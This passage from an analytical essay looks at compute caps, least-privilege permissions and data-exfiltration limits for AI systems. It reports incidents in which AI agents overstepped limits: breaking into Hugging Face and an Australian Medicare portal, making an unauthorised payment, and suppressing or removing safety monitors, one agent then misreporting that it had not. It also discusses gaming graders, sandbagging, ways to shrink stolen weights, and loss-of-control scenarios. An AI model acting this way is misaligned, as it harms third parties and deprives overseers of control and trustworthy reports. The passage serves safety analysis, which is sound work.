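which saves less than 2%. The calculation ignores constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower. To halve the time, the list would need about 10^376 numbers, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The exponent for shortest routes fell only to 2.9995. The result matters for caps mainly because specialists had treated these assumptions as safe enough to build other results on, and they were false. A later method could lower the exponents further.

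Ordinary engineering had a much larger effect on the resources needed to factor large numbers. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large public number. The public record for factoring numbers from a well-known set of RSA challenges had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September. Both used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips and run it on idle machines.

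Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual formula for the best known method. The agents made that work feasible without a new theory of factoring. An operator who estimates what a compute cap allows from today's software could therefore underestimate it. Idle machines are also easy to leave out when counting the compute a system can reach.

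Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips. By the same formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the new record, and breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. Doubling the key length therefore gives defenders a huge margin against faster hardware and better programming, though a sufficiently good new method could remove it.

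On 2 December, three US agencies jointly warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but they urged businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

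Some limits don't depend on conjectures about which problems are hard to compute, because the attacker lacks information, not computing power. If someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never uses the key again, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. An agent that sees only the encrypted text can't work out which message is real, however much compute it has. A randomly chosen six-digit code protects an account for the same reason, provided the account allows only a few guesses. Where operators have a choice, this kind of protection is a better basis for a limit than one that merely takes a lot of compute to break.

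### Physical limits

Physics also limits computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, uses about 700 watts to perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^-13 joules each. That is more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum. Each operation involves many bits, but even if it had to erase a thousand of them, the chip would use over 200,000 times the minimum.

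A cap on electricity in principle permits far more computation than present chips can do within it. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. Physical limits restrict only the number of operations, not how much an agent achieves with each one.

### Proposals to cap compute worldwide

Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10^27 operations on the total compute behind any AI output and 10^20 operations a second on the speed of any system. The limit on total compute was above any training run at the time. The speed limit would allow a system about 100,000 H100 chips, by the figures in Keep the Future Human. It is also a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, so a machine could stay within it and still run far faster than a human.

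Such limits are practical to enforce because the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Aguirre proposes enforcing the limits with chips that stop working unless they keep receiving cryptographic permission. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox* describes similar chips. An inspector could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages, since no signal travels faster than light. These locks rely on cryptography, so an advance that broke the cipher they use could weaken the cap on compute.

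In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre acknowledges that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make compute limits less effective. He proposes adjusting the limits, and moving to rules based on risk or capability if compute stops being a useful measure. He values the limits mainly for the time they would provide. He also accepts that, unless the limits were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt society, so he would add strict legal liability and licensing.

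His starting limits now look too high even for their main purpose, preventing superintelligence. A cap of 10^27 operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the best in the world, because each used at most a tenth of that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

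The restrictions on research are there because a limit on training can't last without them. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, 10^24 operations would achieve after three years what took about 2 × 10^26 at the start, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a few people can develop an idea with ordinary equipment, and copying it takes almost no effort. But a ban would be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, 10^24 operations would achieve after three years only what took 3.4 × 10^24 at the start.

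backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

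An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so 8,000 of them could do it in one year. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year, training one in a year would take about 1,300 chips after one year of progress and 37 after three. An inspector has a good chance of finding 8,000 chips, which need a large building and several megawatts of power, but 37 would fit in a small room.

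Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then might reduce this to 10^26. On these guesses, the most dangerous capabilities still require a large cluster. A treaty signed today could rely on that for perhaps a year or two, but not for a decade unless it also slowed research.

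IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that, since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating developers' models from 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the higher figure could miss capable models, and that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Setting this threshold too low would do less damage than setting a ban too low, because it would only trigger oversight.

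A limit could also apply to a result of training instead of the compute used. OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. More efficient pretraining would not weaken this limit, because it would apply however little compute a model needed to reach that loss. But later training can raise capability without changing the pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, yet Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. A loss limit could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

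Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success and can teach it to seek rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic would instead rely on tests of finished models' capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, along with a measure of how much AI contributes to its own development. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. This approach would track danger more closely than a count of operations does, but regulators would have to measure capabilities reliably, and a system could mislead them by deliberately underperforming. Counting chips avoids that problem, but the count has to be revised often to remain useful.

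## What has happened to limits on deployed systems

An operator may forbid an AI system to use the internet while a forgotten connection still gives it access. The harm ceiling H*(B) depends on the limit in force, which is whatever the cables, account settings and software prevent, so a correct calculation from the written limit can still give the wrong answer.

A limit can fail in three ways. It can be absent, because nobody set it or nothing enforces it. It can be badly specified, so that it works as designed but its designers overlooked a way around it or a harm it allows. Or the system can defeat it by getting past a barrier that was actually in its way. Greater ability matters most in the third case, because a weaker system would have stayed behind the barrier.

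### Giving a system only what its task needs

Security engineers have long tried to reduce such failures with the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the access the job requires. A program that prints payslips, for example, needs to read the payroll but doesn't need to change it. If it can only read the payroll, a fault in the program can't change anyone's salary there, and neither can a thief who takes the program over. Engineers can apply the principle without estimating how capable the program is, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it for AI.

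Stix and colleagues apply the principle to AI through a framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the place where it will work. A system that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps choose its targets are both military systems, but a fault in the targeting system could do far more harm. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. They would reject a few uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

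The operator then checks whether the task needs each affordance and permission, what else each one would make possible, and whether the system could talk a user into granting more. The operator repeats the review whenever the risks change, such as when a more capable model replaces the old one. Regular reviews are a sensible response to the erosion of limits, but working out what else an affordance makes possible gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

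Stix and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. It starts with access to the mail server, the user's calendar, the internet and the files on the user's computer. It has permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. The operator can cut this back step by step:

| Change | Harm it rules out | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove internet access | Browsing or posting on the web | Replies that need a web search |
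| Allow archiving but not deleting | Permanent loss of emails | Almost nothing |
| Allow access to one folder that only the user can fill | Sending any other file from the computer | Time spent choosing files |
| Show only the current email thread | Leaking other correspondence | Replies that draw on older emails |
| Show when the user is busy, but not why | Leaking details of appointments | Advice on which meetings could move |
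| Block attachment downloads | Infecting the computer through an attachment | Summaries of attached documents |
| Require approval for every email | Sending anything the user has rejected | Time spent reading drafts |

The ban on deletion is the easiest to recommend because it makes the assistant only slightly less useful. After all seven changes, the assistant can do little more than draft replies to one conversation at a time and wait for approval.

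The first six changes work against an assistant of any ability if the mail software enforces them. If the operator just tells the assistant not to delete anything, the limit works only if the assistant obeys. The approval rule also depends on the user, who may not notice what is wrong with a well-written draft. Stix and colleagues add that letting the assistant ask for more access would make it more useful but less safe, because some users would agree without thinking about the consequences.

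According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent after misinterpreting instructions and permissions. Apparently, no effective limit on deletion was in place. The model's greater ability had little to do with the losses, since any program with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones.

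### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data is an action bandwidth limit whose effectiveness depends unusually little on how intelligent the AI is. Anthropic adopted one in May 2025, when it tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. The cap restricts how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. A person who obtained the weights could run a copy elsewhere without Anthropic's safeguards, and so could the model itself.

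The protection comes from the size of the file. If the weights take up a terabyte and only a gigabyte a day can leave, copying them takes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days.

Sending the whole file through that connection would take almost three years, however intelligent the thief. Theft is still possible under the cap, but the operator has that long to notice it.

An intelligent thief can still find ways to send less data. Many models that store each parameter in 16 bits still work fairly well with four, which would cut the 1,000 days to 250. A system might also train a small model to imitate the large one and send that instead. A 20-gigabyte imitation would take 20 days to send, though it would probably be less capable. As algorithmic efficiency improves, a file of a given size can hold a more capable model, so the same cap provides less protection.

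Side channels can also shorten the theft. A forgotten route that carries nine gigabytes a day would reduce the 1,000 days to 100. So would ten data centres with a gigabyte allowance each, if a thief could send a different tenth of the file from each one. Ordinary traffic uses the allowance too. A gigabyte is roughly 250 million tokens of text, so a company that serves many customers may need a much higher cap, and a thief could hide stolen data among the answers.

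The cap also doesn't protect small secrets. At a gigabyte a day, a 10-kilobyte file containing a password or a description of a new training method takes less than a second to send.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents in its training and tests were supposed to work separately, on isolated virtual computers. For many tasks, OpenAI had also turned off internet access. But it had deliberately made an exception to the isolation by letting agents use a shared internal service to install software.

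From May, agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without authorisation. In July they entered Hugging Face's systems, largely to find answers to their test questions, and then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The isolation was badly specified because its designers had not accounted for everything the exception made possible. Greater ability also mattered a good deal, since the agents defeated real defences at both companies using previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI says the main model involved was highly capable, and that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards stop them.

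The amount of computation also mattered. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 questions in the test, and 93% of the questions that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents that did most to cause the incident used very large amounts of reasoning, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer. A cap on test-time compute might have ended many of these attempts before they became dangerous. But agents pooled the compute of separate runs by sharing their discoveries, so a cap on each run would not have limited what they could do together.

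OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. One team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July repair did not realise how significant it was. An alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, led OpenAI to uncover the full extent of the activity.

A cap of one gigabyte a day would let out about a twentieth of a terabyte of data in 54 days, so slow detection is a good reason to have one. But the cap would hold only if agents could not reach the equipment that enforced it, which is harder to guarantee once they have administrator access.

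### Other cases that OpenAI published

OpenAI then set up a page for disclosing such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and used it to make an unauthorised payment. The model's written reasoning raised the question of permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

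Nothing in the published account suggests that the model had to break through a barrier to use the wallet, so the limit was probably absent. The case also shows that a money cap, such as a $20 balance, limits what a system can spend from its own account but not from other accounts it finds.

In another case, a government website refused a model's request, and the model bypassed the site's access controls to download 24 years of hospital-bed data, although its reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader marked some of its answers correct. OpenAI did not discover three of the four cases published that week until August or September.

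Grading errors like this are a serious problem in training. Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks OpenAI's agents were probably rewarded for cheating that the scoring program did not detect. OpenAI likewise found that training had reinforced its model's tendency to probe the limits of its tools. A limit that can be bypassed during training can therefore do lasting damage, because the system can learn that bypassing limits is rewarded.

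CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that Anthropic had incidents too, with its models breaking into three organisations during testing.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, refused its request for information. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent got round the portal's blocks and gained unauthorised access to files. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, although a research task should only have required reading.

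The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records.

The portal restricted access, but the agent got past the restriction. OpenAI seems not to have set a limit of its own, since the agent had live internet access and apparently nothing confined it to public pages. Ability and persistence both mattered, because a program that gave up when denied access would have done no harm. But getting in may not have taken exceptional skill, since the portal was an old system and the government now wants to move its data to a better-protected one.

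Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox and said it had spent the last month of the delay checking the facts.

### Permission to weaken the monitors

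On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed safety alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages applied to them. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly told the user that it had not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that both agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards.

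The first instruction was badly specified because it apparently did not mention alerts. In the second case, another agent clearly told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor, but the Astra agent passed on a vaguer requirement when it delegated the work. Enforcement was weak in both cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a gap in how it enforced monitoring on work that its agents launch, and that nothing automatically stopped either run.

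The agents needed only ordinary programming skill to do this, and they already had permission to change the code that monitored them. Under least privilege, an agent with an engineering task would have no such permission, so it could not switch the monitor off however it interpreted its instructions. OpenAI has told an automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to end any kind of work that lacks an adequate case for how it is monitored.

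OpenAI does not yet know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it. A lack of understanding might go away as models become more capable, but models that tend to avoid monitoring would presumably get better at finding excuses to do so.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer reports that when AISI put Astra in an environment like those that led to the summer's incidents, its behaviour was just as concerning. A newer model may misbehave less often in routine work and still be dangerous when a hard task gives it a reason to get past a limit.

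### Limits that held and incidents that nobody reported

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often limits fail. If an agent meets a barrier and stops, the operator has nothing to publish, so the record leaves out most of the successes. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or that a company did not disclose. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company did not disclose this because the incident resembled cases it had already shared. No US law required disclosure, according to Fortune (2026), though EU rules set deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the worst.

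METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The split probably depends more on what each company publishes than on how its agents behave.

Public accounts also tend to omit details that would explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. Without such records, it can be hard to tell whether a limit was missing or an agent defeated it, so some of the judgements above are tentative.

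All of these incidents involve systems near human level, whose actions people could largely reconstruct afterwards. If such a system can get past a limit, a far more capable one with the same access and aims presumably could too. When a limit holds against today's systems, that is much weaker evidence that it will hold against future ones, unless it depends on something that greater ability shouldn't change, such as the size of a file.

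### Pressure to widen access

Operators may also loosen the limits themselves. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI judged that models then in use had little opportunity to cause significant harm by secretly pursuing their own aims, but expected the danger to grow as people gave them more complex tasks with real consequences. By March 2026, OpenAI was using an AI monitor to review tens of millions of interactions by its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The company relies on AI for this because reviewing that many interactions by hand would be impractical.

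Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to undermine their own framework in the long run. A more capable system can do more valuable work if it has more access, and an organisation that withholds access may fall behind its competitors. They argue that society will therefore probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control. Operators might grant that access, or the system might use what it has to obtain more. A malfunction, caused by the system's goals or by an ordinary fault, could then set off the disaster.

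Stix and colleagues think that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that an advanced system will never malfunction. That conclusion depends on how fast the risk falls. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would always stay below 2%. Safety is therefore possible without a guarantee of zero risk, but protection must improve faster than growing access and ability add to the danger. Stix and colleagues themselves hope that testing, monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans could hold off a disaster indefinitely.

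Operators can widen access in steps and withdraw it when something goes wrong. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. It also paused internal use of one model to build new safeguards. thezvi praised the pause but argued that the underlying misalignment remained. IT Brief UK reports that the new safeguards monitor where a whole session is heading and can pause it if the model seems to be bypassing a boundary.

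Withdrawal cannot retrieve weights or secrets that have already got out. It is also disruptive if, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, an organisation has come to depend on the system. Operators also have to know that something has gone wrong before they can respond. An operator who widened access every month, and took as long to discover a breach as OpenAI took to discover the Medicare one, would have widened access at least once more before learning of it. To use each step as a test, operators would have to wait until they could reasonably expect to have found any problems before widening access again, which might take months.
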